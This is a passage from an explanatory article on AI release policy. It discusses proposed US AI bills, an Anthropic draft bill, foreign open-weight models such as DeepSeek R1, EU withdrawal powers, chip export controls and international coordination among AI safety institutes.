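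Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. It would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A threshold that high would exclude a model that helps thousands of criminals commit small frauds, and officials would have to predict a catastrophe before they could act.

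None of these proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act a month after announcing it. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help the bills' sponsors, but the bills would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

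The three main bills are also about advanced models, so a university team with a hazardous dataset or a small laboratory with a biological design tool would probably still decide for itself whether to withhold it.

### When someone abroad publishes a similar model

CFG's *Beyond the binary* gives an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which did better than Opus 4 on a set of general benchmarks. CFG acknowledges that those benchmarks don't measure the dangers Anthropic was testing for, so R1 may have been less useful to a weapon-maker. But no US authority could have stopped DeepSeek from publishing the weights if R1 had been more useful.

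A national body could ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove a foreign model and, if the law allowed, forbid businesses in its own country to host or sell it. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already require a developer, wherever it is based, to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. A company that wants European customers has a reason to comply, but one that gives its model away may not. Copies would also remain on other sites and on private computers. In 2013, when the US State Department ordered the American group Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a printable gun, people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. If courts decided that weights were speech, an American ban on downloading foreign weights might also violate listeners' right to receive them.

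Governments can try to act earlier by controlling the chips that developers need to train a model. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but these restrictions too depend on enforcement. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that a customer had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

Reviewing only domestic models would still give defenders time. A 2024 estimate that CFG cites put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If a review body keeps a dangerous American model private, defenders may have that long to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures before a foreign model catches up. The delay helps much less if nobody uses it, so a board that restricts a model should also say who needs to prepare and for what. The board could also test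 foreign models as soon as they appear, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and warn the people most exposed.

Preventing the release itself would require an agreement between governments. CFG wants national AI safety institutes to develop shared risk thresholds and tests, but notes that their priorities differ. Britain's institute focuses on the most advanced models, while Singapore's focuses on particular applications. Shared tests would make it harder for a developer to claim that its model was safe when other countries' testers had found otherwise, but they would not oblige a government to stop one of its own companies from releasing a model.

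Fouchier had to satisfy authorities in two countries to publish his paper, because the work was done in a Dutch laboratory with American money. A developer may need the consent of only one government, or of none, to release an open-weight model. The unilateralist's curse then applies to countries as well as laboratories, and the most permissive country with a capable developer decides for all the others whether such a model is released.
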